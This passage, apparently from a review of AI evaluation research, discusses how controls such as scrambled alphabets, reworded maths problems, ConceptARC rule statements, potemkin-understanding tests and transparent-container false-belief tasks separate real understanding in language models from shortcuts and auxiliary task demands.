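The reply shows that GPT-4, when it can use code to count, can find a rule and apply it in an alphabet it has never seen. A sceptic could object that the code turns an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one, since "12, 13, 14, 15 becomes 12, 13, 14, 17" is an ordinary number puzzle. Webb and colleagues answer that people also solve problems by restating them in familiar terms, and that GPT-4 did so without a hint. Difficulty with counting is a weaker explanation for errors on the simplest of Lewis and Mitchell's problems, many of which require only the next or previous letter.

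Newer models have largely overcome the difficulty. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tested five of them on 600 problems with steps of one place and 600 with steps of two.

| Model | Steps of one place | Steps of two places |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
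| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People scored 51.5% on the two-place problems in the earlier study. GPT-5.4's score shows that the model doesn't depend on the order of the ordinary alphabet. But Long and colleagues used a single scrambled alphabet, and the problem set had been online for years. Using a new alphabet for every problem would be a better control and would take almost no extra work.

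Some of the low scores may be due to the marking. In one problem, x k l y w changes to x y l k w. The intended rule is to sort the letters into the order of the scrambled alphabet, but swapping the second and fourth letters has the same effect. For h r q a j, sorting gives j r q a h, but swapping gives h a q r j. Webb and colleagues found that GPT-4 with code missed the intended answer on all ten of the two-place problems about repairing a sequence, but followed a valid rule of this sort each time. Long and colleagues accepted only the intended answer. Qwen3.8-27B scored 3% on that kind of problem, though it may have found a rule every time.

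### New names, new numbers

A scrambled alphabet changes the facts a solver has to reason from, but other controls change only features that should not matter. Lewis and Mitchell, for example, used grids of digits in which the solver fills an empty cell, which had always been at the bottom right. When they moved it to a random position, GPT-4's score fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 could identify the empty cell in all nine positions of a simple grid, so a failure to locate it does not explain the drop. Replacing the digits with symbols barely changed GPT-4's or people's scores. GPT-4 had apparently learned something that depended on the usual layout but not on the digits.

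The best-known control of this kind is GSM-Symbolic, which Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues introduced in 2024. It is based on GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems. *LPDS* (2026) describes how they turned 100 of these problems into templates whose names and numbers can vary. For example, "Mia buys 4 boxes of 6 pencils and gives away 5" might become "Omar buys 7 boxes of 8 pencils and gives away 9". The steps are the same, but the answer changes from 19 to 47, so a memorised answer would be wrong. Other versions add an irrelevant sentence, such as one about the colour of the boxes.

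Models scored lower on the new versions, and adding one clause cut accuracy by up to 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were copying reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning. Many people cited the result as proof that language models don't understand arithmetic.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) reports a new analysis of 20 models. The drop from the original problems to the reworded ones was too large to put down to chance for only eight of them. Small drops are expected with so few problems, because a model that would get 90% right in the long run can easily score anywhere from 84% to 96% on a set of 100. The reworded problems also tended to have larger numbers, which make arithmetic harder for children as well as models. This explained part or all of the decline in several cases. Only two of the 20 models seemed to rely purely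 on patterns from their training.

The new analysis doesn't explain away the larger effect of an irrelevant clause, but that effect has weakened in stronger models. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applies seven kinds of change to the same 100 problems, each at several strengths. Irrelevant text caused only one model, the small GPT-4o-mini, to collapse, and the stronger models handled most changes of wording and format. Raising the strength step by step improves on GSM-Symbolic because it shows how much change a model can tolerate. A single measured drop in accuracy doesn't distinguish a model that fails at the first unfamiliar word from one that fails only when the problem contains a lot of irrelevant text.

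### The rule as well as the answer

Altered items can show that a model has a rule that works on new cases, but not which rule. One way to find out is to ask the model to state the rule it used.

Researchers have mostly used puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) for this, which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out how the first grid in each pair turns into the second, then apply the same change to a new grid. Models usually get the grids as text, with a number from 0 to 9 for each colour. In a 2024 competition, the best program solved about 54% of a hidden set. Soon afterwards, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 solved 88% of another set, which many people took as a sign of humanlike abstract reasoning. People had averaged 64% on a somewhat easier set.

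*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) introduces simpler puzzles grouped by concept, such as inside and outside or top and bottom. Each of the 16 concepts has ten puzzles with three test grids each, for a total of 480 items. A trick that happens to work on one puzzle about insides and outsides should fail on others on the same concept.

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three models for the rule along with the grid, and compared their rules with those that people had given in the original study. They sorted the rules into three classes. An intended rule uses the concept the puzzle was about. A "correct but unintended" rule fits all the examples without using that concept. An incorrect rule doesn't fit the examples. The table gives the exact results, which were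 rounded in the NeurIPS keynote.

| | Correct grids | Intended rule, when the grid was correct | Correct but unintended | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| People | 73% | 91.1% | 3.9% | 5.0% |

In one puzzle, the solver has to return the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to take the colours that occur least often, put their code numbers in order and return the second smallest. If the row is 2, 5, 8, both rules give 5. If it is 8, 2, 5, the middle colour is 2, but Claude's rule still gives 5. The code numbers are arbitrary labels, so Claude's rule produced the correct grid only by coincidence. In another puzzle, the solver has to identify the shape at the bottom of a stack. Claude picked the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle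 around it. This works when the covered shape shows fewer of its cells, but fails when a thin shape lies on top. The rule gives the right answer on all of that puzzle's test grids, so no accuracy score would reveal the flaw.

A stated rule is useful evidence only if the model used it. In more than 90% of cases the rule matched the grid the model had produced, whether or not the grid was correct. But when Beger and colleagues ran 48 of the items three times, a model's three rules for an item fell into the same class in only about 55% of cases. The table therefore describes general tendencies better than how a model solves a particular puzzle.

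The difference between people and models is also less certain than it looks. For about 19% of people's correct grids, the researchers could not classify the rule because it was missing or unclear, and the 91.1% figure excludes these cases. If people had missed the concept in all of them, the human figure would be 74%, about the same as o3's. People also saw the grids as coloured pictures, so numeric colour codes could not mislead them. Nobody has tested whether people given rows of digits would use the same shortcuts as the models. Beger and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that the claims of humanlike reasoning were based on models' scores with digits.

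When the models got pictures instead of text, scoring only their grids would have understated their grasp of the concepts rather than overstated it. Gemini produced the correct grid for 5.8% of the items but stated the intended rule for 23.5%. It often misread the size of the grid or put an object slightly out of place.

In a preliminary experiment, the same team tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, on puzzles with the ten digits replaced by symbols such as ! and &. They ran each version twice. On ARC-AGI-1, the original ARC, the model's scores fell from 77% and 81% with digits to 63% and 67% with symbols. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, they fell from about 23% to 17% and 13%. The researchers suspect that models have trained too much on puzzles in the standard digit format. GPT-5.2 kept about four-fifths of its success on ARC-AGI-1, so shortcuts that rely on the digits can explain only part of that success.

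New puzzles provide a further check, since the original ConceptARC has been public since 2023 and models may have trained on it. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates puzzles for the same 16 concepts, and checked 1,600 of them by hand. Each has ten test grids instead of three. Eight models with public weights averaged 31% on the new puzzles and 54% on the old ones. Contamination could explain the gap, but some of the new puzzles are probably harder, such as those that show a count as coloured stripes across the grid.

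Using ten test grids per puzzle is the more informative change. The best of these models, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the grids. If it had either found the right rule and applied it perfectly or found no rule, it would have solved all ten grids for 63% of the puzzles and none for the rest. If it had always known the rule but made random mistakes, it would have solved all ten for about 1%. It actually solved all ten for 23% of the puzzles and at least one for 93%. So for many puzzles it probably had a rule that covered only some cases, which three test grids could easily have failed to reveal. Mondorf and colleagues left out the leading commercial models, so the result doesn't show how those would do.

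ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark in the series, replaces the fixed puzzles with small interactive games where players must discover the rules and the goal by acting. Their moves can also show testers what rule they have in mind, without testers having to ask. For example, a player who suspects that a door opens for blue keys can test the idea by trying a red one.

### Two invented languages

All of these controls alter familiar material. *Testing “True” Language Understanding in LLMs*, a post by an engineering student on the forum LessWrong, instead proposes inventing two languages, A and B, for the same small set of concepts. "Red circle" might be "zix-kol" in A and "nare-tup" in B. A model learns each language separately, without seeing any translations, and then has to translate from one to the other. The post argues that a model that has learned how each language maps to the concepts can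 use A's mapping to get from "zix-kol" to the concept of a red circle, then reverse B's mapping to get to "nare-tup". By the same argument, a model that has learned only which words go together in each language could not translate this way.

The difficulty is in how the model learns the mappings. Suppose it sees only text, and the languages have words for three colours and four shapes, which occur equally often in all 12 combinations. The model can work out which words are colours, because there are three of them and each combines with the same four others, but it can't tell which colour each word names. There are 6 ways to pair up the colour words and 24 for the shape words, so 144 possible dictionaries fit the texts equally well. Even someone who fully understood colours and shapes could only guess which dictionary was right.

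The tester could make the task possible by making some combinations more common than others. If red circles come up most often in both sets of texts, the model can match the most frequent phrase in A with the most frequent phrase in B, and continue down the list. But it can do this by matching structure alone, and it would produce the same translations if the 12 phrases were about three sizes of four animals instead. Success would show that the model had found the pattern the two languages share, but not that it knew what either was about.

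Whether a richer pattern would amount to meaning depends on one's view of meaning. Piantadosi and Hill argue that a concept's meaning is its role among other concepts. On that view, a model that matched two whole languages, including their words for blood, fire and embarrassment, would have grasped much of what "red" means. Bender and Koller would conclude instead that translation doesn't require understanding. A language of seven words has so little structure that even Piantadosi and Hill would credit the model with little understanding.

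Readers of the post pointed out that machines already do something similar. Google's multilingual translation system can translate between two languages without being trained on translations between them. However, it was trained on translations between each of them and other languages, which the proposal forbids. Readers also mentioned research on translation with no parallel texts at all.

Pictures would make it a better test. The model could learn A from one set of captioned photographs and B from a different set, with every combination equally common. All 144 dictionaries would then fit the texts, and only the colours and shapes in the photographs could show which was right. In a harder version, the tester could leave red squares out of the photographs for A and blue circles out of those for B, then ask the model to translate A's phrase for "red square" into B. A model that matched the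 two missing combinations would wrongly answer with B's phrase for "blue circle". Success would be good evidence that the model connects the words to visible features. It would partly meet Bender and Koller's demand for a link to something outside language, though only for things a camera can see.

### Rivals who test each other's explanations

Other researchers found many of the weaknesses described above. Hodel and West questioned Webb's problems, Webb's group questioned the scrambled alphabets, and a later team found the larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Melanie Mitchell argues that AI research needs much more of this scrutiny. She offers six principles from the study of babies and animals. She says researchers should watch for their tendency to see human traits in machines, and should be skeptical of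 every hypothesis, including their own, and design controls to test it. They should also vary the test items, investigate how a system gets its answers, and distinguish what it can do from what a particular test lets it show. Finally, they should study its errors and publish negative results.

Her example is a dispute about infants. In a 2007 study, babies watched a wooden circle with eyes try and fail to climb a hill. In one scene a triangle pushed it to the top, and in another a square pushed it back down. The babies could then reach for either shape, and nearly all chose the helper. The researchers controlled for simpler explanations, such as a liking for upward movement, and concluded that infants as young as six months prefer those who help.

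In 2012 another group, led by Damian Scarf, noticed that the circle bounced when it reached the top, so the babies might simply have liked the bouncing. The group filmed new versions in which the circle bounced only after the helper's push, only after the hinderer's, or after both. The babies' choices followed the bouncing, and when the circle bounced in both scenes they split evenly. In 2015 J. K. Hamlin, the original study's first author, replied with new experiments suggesting that small differences in Scarf's scenes had kept the babies from seeing that the circle was trying to get to the top. In 2024, researchers in 37 laboratories repeated the original study with many more infants and found no significant preference for the helper.

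The researchers in this dispute were careful, and the first study had better controls than most benchmarks do. It still took 17 years and a very large sample to get a fairly clear answer. Mitchell observes that AI conferences tend to dismiss such work as "incremental".

Commercial models can make replication harder because companies can withdraw them. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-3 by the time Lewis and Mitchell tested the digit grids. Models with public weights avoid this problem because anyone who doubts a finding can run the same model again. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) used one such model, Mixtral-8x7B, to replicate Webb's study and confirmed the original result on the digit grids. Their paper has the same main title as Webb's, *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*.

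Even when everyone accepts a control, it may be unclear what a failure means. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, note that people reason more reliably when the content of a problem supports the correct inference. A person who misjudges a valid argument about absurd things still has some grasp of logic, though a fragile one. The same may be true of a model whose score drops when the alphabet changes.

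To tell a fragile grasp from none, a tester can compare the lower score with what pattern matching alone would produce. BERT got nearly everything wrong on the HANS items where its shortcut failed, as a model relying on that shortcut would. By contrast, GPT-4 scored 21.7% on the scrambled alphabet, where a guesser would score close to zero because solvers have to write out the answer themselves. A tester can also supply the one skill that the control may have disrupted. GPT-4 reached the level of people when code gave it the positions of the letters. It still had to find the rule and apply it to a new string, so the positions would not have been enough if it had no grasp of the analogies.

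## Does explaining a concept show that a model can use it?

Teachers ask students to define terms because a student who can define one correctly can usually recognise examples of it and make up new ones. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues doubt that the same is true of language models in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, and then wrote lines that did not rhyme. When asked whether the lines rhymed, it said they did not.

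The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages, which were facades with no houses behind them. A model has potemkin understanding if it correctly answers the questions that would prove that a person understands a concept, but gets the concept wrong elsewhere.

### Why an exam can be short

An examiner can't check every use a student might make of a concept. According to Mancoridis and colleagues, short exams still work because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. For example, someone who thinks the three lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so an examiner needs very few questions to find the mistake.

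The researchers state this formally. X is the set of all strings relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and examples. An interpretation f is a function that labels each string in X as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. Fₕ is the set of interpretations that people can have, and Fₗ is the set that language models can have. A keystone set is a minimal set of strings that exposes every human misunderstanding, meaning that any f in Fₕ that agrees with f* on all of them must be f*.

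Suppose that people interpret "haiku" in only three ways. The table compares them with a model that has an interpretation of its own.

| | The definition "lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables" | A 5-7-5 poem | A 5-8-5 poem | A 4-4-4 poem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct interpretation, f* | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Person who believes in 5-8-5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Person who accepts any three lines | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
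| Model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For people, the definition alone is a keystone set, because only a person with the correct interpretation accepts it. The model also accepts the definition but wrongly accepts the 5-8-5 poem, a combination of answers that no person in the table gives. The model therefore has potemkin understanding, and the 5-8-5 poem is what the researchers call a potemkin.

An exam built on keystones is valid for models if they misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people (Fₗ = Fₕ), or in only some of those ways. If models also misunderstand concepts in other ways, a perfect score no longer proves that a model's interpretation is f*. The score still predicts how the model will do on more questions of the same kind, but it doesn't show that the model can do the other things that a person with that score could do.

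This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't show that models actually misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't. For that, the researchers needed experiments.

### Defining a concept, then using it

Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Of the 224 definitions, 94.2% were correct. The researchers then tested whether each model could use the concepts it had defined correctly.

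| Task | What the model has to do | Potemkin rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Decide whether something is an example of the concept | 0.55 | 27.5% |
| Generate | Write an example that meets extra conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Change an example so that it fits the concept, or no longer does | 0.40 | 40% |

The potemkin rate for classifying is twice the share of wrong answers. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions gets half of them wrong, and the researchers wanted guessing to score 1. They did not double the rates for generating and editing, because guessing would not produce a valid haiku half the time. Classifying therefore has the highest published rate, although the models gave a larger share of wrong answers when generating and editing.

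The averages hide large differences between subjects. When asked to generate examples, Gemini 2.0 Flash got all of them wrong in game theory but only 18% wrong for psychological biases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes in generating or editing examples of biases. But every model was wrong between 31% and 41% of the time when it had to say whether a bias was present in a Reddit post.

### Models that reject their own answers

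A model that consistently used a 5-8-5 syllable rule for haikus would write 5-8-5 poems and call them haikus. To test whether the models' mistakes were consistent in this way, the researchers asked nine models to write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate query, they asked each model whether each text it had written was an example.

The models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases. The published incoherence score is 0.22 because this rate is also doubled, so that guessing scores 1. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, and o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, only 1.5% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did no better than guessing on game theory. The researchers conclude that models have conflicting representations of the same idea, but they found very little evidence of conflict in o3-mini.

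They also developed an automatic test that can cover any subject. It begins with a question from MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark. If the model answers correctly, it writes five related questions, answers them, and grades each answer in a separate query. The model also writes a version of each answer with a subtle error, which it should later grade as incorrect. Without these altered answers, a model that approved everything would get a perfect score.

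In one example, Claude correctly identified second cousins, then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It gave the right answer, third cousins, but marked it wrong.

The models' grades differed from the expected ones 31% of the time, which gives a rate of 0.62 when doubled. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on potemkins. If a model rejects a wrong answer, it made a mistake when answering. If it rejects a correct answer, as Claude did, it made a mistake when grading. If it approves a wrong answer, it made both mistakes, and the test counts neither. There are therefore at least as many mistakes as disagreements.

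This works only if every mistake comes from misunderstanding the concept. The model was instructed to approve an answer only if the reasoning was completely correct, so it might have rejected a correct answer over a small flaw in the explanation. It might also have failed to introduce a real error when altering an answer, and then correctly approved that answer.

The two tests rank the models differently. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted themselves most often in the first test but had two of the three lowest rates of unexpected grades in the second. Gemini 2.0 Flash rarely contradicted itself in the first test, but 43% of its grades in the second were unexpected. A model that approved everything would get 50%, so Gemini may just have been too lenient. If both tests measured how confused a model's concepts are, their results should have agreed more closely.

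### The generative AI paradox

An earlier paper, *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), compared what models can produce with what they can understand. It proposes that models can produce expert-looking work without the understanding a person would need to do the same. Ananya quotes one of the researchers, Nouha Dziri, as saying that for people "understanding is a prerequisite" for generating the correct text.

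The hypothesis compares a person and a model that are equally good at generating answers to a task t:

g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

Here g is the generation score, u is the understanding score, and ε is a margin large enough to matter. The hypothesis holds for a task if the person's understanding score exceeds the model's by more than ε.

The researchers measured understanding in two ways. One was selective evaluation, in which a model had to choose the right answer to the same kind of problem from a list. On 10 of 13 language datasets, at least one of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 beat people at generating answers but did worse than people at choosing them. Both models showed this pattern on seven. When GPT-4 had to pick the best summary of a news article, it was always right if the other summaries were obviously wrong, but only 19% of the time if they were subtly wrong.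 People stayed accurate with both.

In interrogative evaluation, a model answered questions about a text it had just written. GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spent years sketching designs for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one design. People answered questions about the models' texts more accurately than the models did. The researchers assumed that people would do even better on their own writing, but did not test this.

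The image experiments provide weaker evidence for the paradox because they used different systems to produce and interpret images. Midjourney made the pictures, and other systems, such as Google's Bard, answered questions about them. The results could therefore reflect differences between the systems rather than a gap between generation and understanding within one model. *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) avoids this problem by testing nine models that both interpret and produce images.

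Later results often show the opposite gap. In *GIR-Bench* (2025), image models often had the knowledge they needed but failed to use it when drawing. One proposed explanation is that many of these models join a strong language model to a separate image generator, and too little information passes between the two. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus scored 0.93 to 0.96 at judging whether an answer was acceptable, but they were worse at listing all the acceptable answers. On one set of problems, GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower for listing than for judging, and Claude Opus scored 0.08 lower. The researchers had turned off step-by-step reasoning, and leaving it on might have helped the models check their lists.

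People also find it easier to recognise an acceptable answer than to list them all, so this gap is less strange than the one from 2023. The direction of the gap depends on the task, so neither result is a general law of how models work. A tester can create a gap in either direction by making the wrong options subtler or the required list longer.

### Would people do better?

The argument about potemkins assumes that people who define a concept correctly can also use it. Mancoridis and colleagues did not test this assumption by giving their tasks to people. Their paper includes examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept would not make, but they chose those examples to make the point.

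*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on LessWrong, objects that students often memorise a definition and pass an exam without being able to apply it. If the objection is right, a definition is not a keystone even for people. A model that defined a concept and then misused it would be making a mistake that people also make, so its answers would not be evidence that Fₗ differs from Fₕ. A human baseline is therefore needed to support the premise that a definition is a keystone for people, as well as to put the models' scores in perspective.

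The researchers partly anticipated this objection. They simulated stricter exams, which a model passed only if it defined a concept and classified several examples correctly. This only slightly raised the chance that a model that passed would answer ten more questions correctly. But ten in a row is a demanding standard, since someone who gets each question right 90% of the time would manage it only 35% of the time.

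Some of the tasks would also be hard for people who understood the concept. In one Reddit post, a young man writes that his girlfriend is secretive about her phone. Experts had to decide whether he showed "naive cynicism", the bias of assuming that other people have selfish motives. They voted in groups of three, so a model could disagree with the official answer and still agree with one of the experts. The models did much better when they wrote their own examples of biases, which suggests that unclear cases or unreliable labels caused some of the errors.

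The game theory tasks had definite answers, but finding one could take some algebra. In a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium, players choose their actions at random, and neither can gain by changing their own odds. A model might have to invent a game in which Player 1 takes Action 1 with probability 0.3. Player 2's two actions must then earn the same on average, or Player 2 would always choose the better one. Suppose one of them pays 8 when Player 1 takes Action 1 and 2 otherwise, while the other pays 1 and 5. Both earn 3.8 on average, since 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 2 = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 5. The model would still have to find payoffs that make Player 1 willing to choose at random too, and a student who could define the equilibrium perfectly might still get the task wrong.

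Ordinary slips can look like misunderstanding. Suppose a reader knows exactly what a haiku is but miscounts the syllables in one line out of ten. All three counts will be right only 73% of the time (0.9³), so the reader will reject 27% of genuine haikus, which is almost the same as the models' error rate for classifying. The formal framework doesn't allow for such slips. An interpretation gives each string a fixed answer, and one wrong answer makes f different from f*, so hardly any person would count as understanding a concept.

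A tester could separate slips from misunderstandings by asking about the 5-8-5 poem many times. The careless reader would usually judge it correctly, and their mistakes would vary. A model with the interpretation in the table would accept the poem every time.

The results for reasoning models are mixed on whether the errors were slips. These models contradicted themselves less than most of the others, as expected if the contradictions came from answering without checking. But DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, got 52% of its edits wrong, compared with 36% for DeepSeek-V3, which answers without extended reasoning.

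The LessWrong post also criticises the doubled rates as inflated, but its corrected table halves the rates for generating and editing too, which the researchers had never doubled. Its writer still takes the results as some evidence that models generalise poorly, and guesses that people would probably not get 20% to 30% wrong. That guess is reasonable for haikus and rhymes but doubtful for the Reddit posts.

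### Do newer models still have the gap?

The models in the benchmark date from 2024 and early 2025, so its rates may not describe current models. Other tests of explaining and applying include some newer models. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) describes models that explained perfectly how to compare decimals but did not reliably compare 9.11 with 9.9 correctly. Claude Sonnet 4 was one of them, although it had worked through the same comparison correctly as a teaching example.

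A model can also fail to follow a rule stated in its prompt. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports a test in which Llama-3.1-70B, a model from 2024, had to say whether all the numbers in a list were positive. The prompt told it to assume that they were, read from left to right, and change its answer if it found a counterexample. These instructions helped on shorter lists, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones. Occasional slips could also explain this, since a reader who misread one number in 100 on average would get through a list of 100 numbers without a mistake only 37% of the time.

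*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) compares how models describe and carry out strategies for firms that compete by choosing a location, like two ice-cream sellers on a beach. In the standard condition, GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy in about 30% of cases and never carried one out. GPT-5-mini did better, and with one kind of prompt it described and carried out correct strategies equally often, in 25.9% of cases. The researchers conclude that this closed the gap between description and action, but their table still lists a gap of 14.8% for that prompt. This is probably the share of cases in which the model described a correct strategy but didn't carry it out. If so, across the 27 cases, the model would have described a correct strategy in seven and carried one out in seven, but done both in only three. In the other four cases where it acted correctly, it would not have described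 a correct strategy. Equal averages therefore don't show that a model acts on its own explanations. Both models are small versions and may not represent the best ones.

The clearest recent parallel to potemkins comes from law. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that leading models can explain a law in plain English and correctly decided all 43 cases under straightforward eligibility rules, but failed on some cases where exceptions had their own exceptions. A simple rule of this kind might grant residents a benefit unless they have spent more than 90 days abroad, but make an exception for those abroad on military service. The harder cases combined several such conditions.

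Some of the eight models tested, which came from two companies, passed whole sets of the harder cases. The researchers also built a system in which a language model writes the rules in a formal language and a separate logic program applies them. Its answers matched the benchmark's formal rules in all 225 cases. This suggests that a model can sometimes state a rule accurately enough for another program to apply, even when models make mistakes applying such rules themselves. On an ability-based account, the combined system has a better claim to understand the law than a language model alone.

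*The Future of Facts* (2026) finds that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 have a related gap between producing facts and checking them, which more reasoning effort did not close. These errors are not potemkins, because under the definition that Mancoridis and colleagues use, a concept must give a rule for classifying new cases, and a fact such as Abraham Lincoln's year of birth doesn't. *Agentic Large Language Models* treats potemkins as one example of a wider gap between knowing and doing, and describes models' understanding in use as real but uneven.

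The legal results also show that a keystone exam for models would be hard to write. An examiner can reuse questions about haikus for years because people keep making the same few mistakes. In *Confidently Wrong*, some failures moved to different cases when companies updated their models. An exam designed around one version's misunderstandings might therefore miss those of the next version.

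## When does a failure not show a lack of understanding?

A wrong answer is good evidence against understanding only if a system that understood would probably have answered correctly. Often, even a system that understood would probably have answered wrongly. Similarly, a student who knows the material may fail an exam because of nerves.

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the terms competence, for what a system can do in principle, and performance, for what it does under the demands of a particular test. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, observe that a model can perform well without competence or poorly despite having it, but that researchers almost always consider only the first possibility. They ask whether a shortcut explains a success, and seldom ask whether something other than missing competence explains a failure.

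Tests of object tracking provide some examples. A simulated agent with object permanence missed hidden rewards because it couldn't use ramps. Molmo2 could follow a card but answered wrongly until it wrote out the card's path. GPT-5.4-mini solved shell games in text but not in images. Psychologists call such obstacles auxiliary task demands, which are things a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure.

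### One piece of grammar, two tests

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested the same knowledge in more and less demanding ways. One item checks whether a model knows that "that" needs a singular noun:

- **Direct form.** The model processes "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs" separately. It passes if it gives the first sentence a higher probability.
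- **Question form.** The prompt shows both sentences, asks which is more grammatically correct, and tells the model to respond with 1 or 2. It passes if it gives the right number a higher probability. The researchers ask twice, with the sentences in either order, and average the results.

Both forms require knowledge of the grammar. The question also requires the model to interpret an instruction, compare two sentences and match the result to a number.

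Hu and Frank ran such comparisons on 13 models with public weights, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They tested the models on grammar, on predicting the last word of a passage, and on two kinds of reasoning problem. In the less demanding form of the reasoning problems, models chose between fixed answers instead of writing one. Models generally did better on the less demanding forms.

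The gap tended to be larger in smaller models, and this trend was statistically significant in every area except one of the two kinds of reasoning. Hu and Frank suggest that larger models have more capacity to spare for things like interpreting the question, much as older children cope better than younger ones with a complicated task. They also tested a single model, OLMo 7B, at ten points during its training and found the same pattern, with its abilities showing up earlier on the less demanding tests.

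A model can also pass a less demanding test without understanding the problem. In one reasoning problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but $3 is a tempting answer. On problems like this, the small models gave slightly more probability to the correct answer than to the tempting one, but much more to odd answers that were neither. They had probably not solved the problems, although the forced choice between the two answers scored them as correct.

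The models in this study were small and are now old. The trend suggests that the largest current models would have little difficulty with a question about two short sentences, but harder tests can place greater demands on them.

### A transparent container

Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what other people believe, want and know. Psychologists test it in children with false-belief tasks, in which somebody believes something untrue. In one, a child learns that a container's label is wrong and has to say what another child will think is inside.

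Michal Kosinski adapted this task for language models. In one story, a container in the freezer is full of ice cream but labelled "jam". Anna, who has never seen the container before, reads the label and is delighted to have found it. The model has to complete the sentence "She loves eating" with "ice cream" or "jam". Anna must think the container holds jam, so the correct answer is "jam". GPT-4 solved 90% of these tasks, and Kosinski suggested that theory of mind may have emerged in language models.

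In 2023 Tomer Ullman changed the story so that the container was transparent. Anna could now see the ice cream, so the correct answer was "ice cream", but GPT-3.5 gave "jam" a probability of 95%. Natalie Shapira and colleagues made the same change to a larger set of stories, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered correctly only 18.8% of the time. Sceptics concluded that the models had passed the original task because it resembled their training text. But the models may have been able to reason about beliefs and failed at a simpler step, such as understanding what "transparent" means.

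In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) tested these explanations by adding the missing steps to the stories one at a time. They used 14 stories and collected 20 answers to each version from each model. Guessing would score 50%.

| What the story says, besides that the container is transparent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 22% | 20% |
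| Anyone can see inside it | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She also recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She also visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |
| She also recognises what it says | not tested | 27% |

Explaining "transparent" made no difference, so the word was probably not the obstacle. GPT-4 improved most when the story said that the character recognised the contents. A model could get that version right by basing its answer on whatever the last sentence mentioned, which would also explain the low score when she recognises what the container "says". But that method should also have worked when she visualises what is inside, and GPT-4 got only 56% of those cases right.

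Whether this counts in GPT-4's favour depends on what theory of mind includes. If it means predicting what people will do given what they know, GPT-4 could do that here, and the missing step was an auxiliary demand. If it also includes working out what people know from what they can see, the missing step was part of the ability. Pi and colleagues say such inferences are arguably crucial to theory of mind, and conclude that the models did something more sophisticated than pattern matching but less robust than what people do.

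People may not be a perfect standard here either, since James Strachan and colleagues reported in 2024 that people were also relatively unsuccessful with transparent containers. The wording may partly explain this. Anna is delighted immediately after reading the label, so a reader could reasonably think the label delighted her.

The scores in this dispute come from models that OpenAI has since replaced, so they do not show how current models would perform. Passing Ullman's stories would prove little about a current model, because the stories have been online since 2023 and may be in its training data. A tester would need new variations, such as a box labelled "tea" that smells strongly of coffee.

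### The Illusion of Thinking

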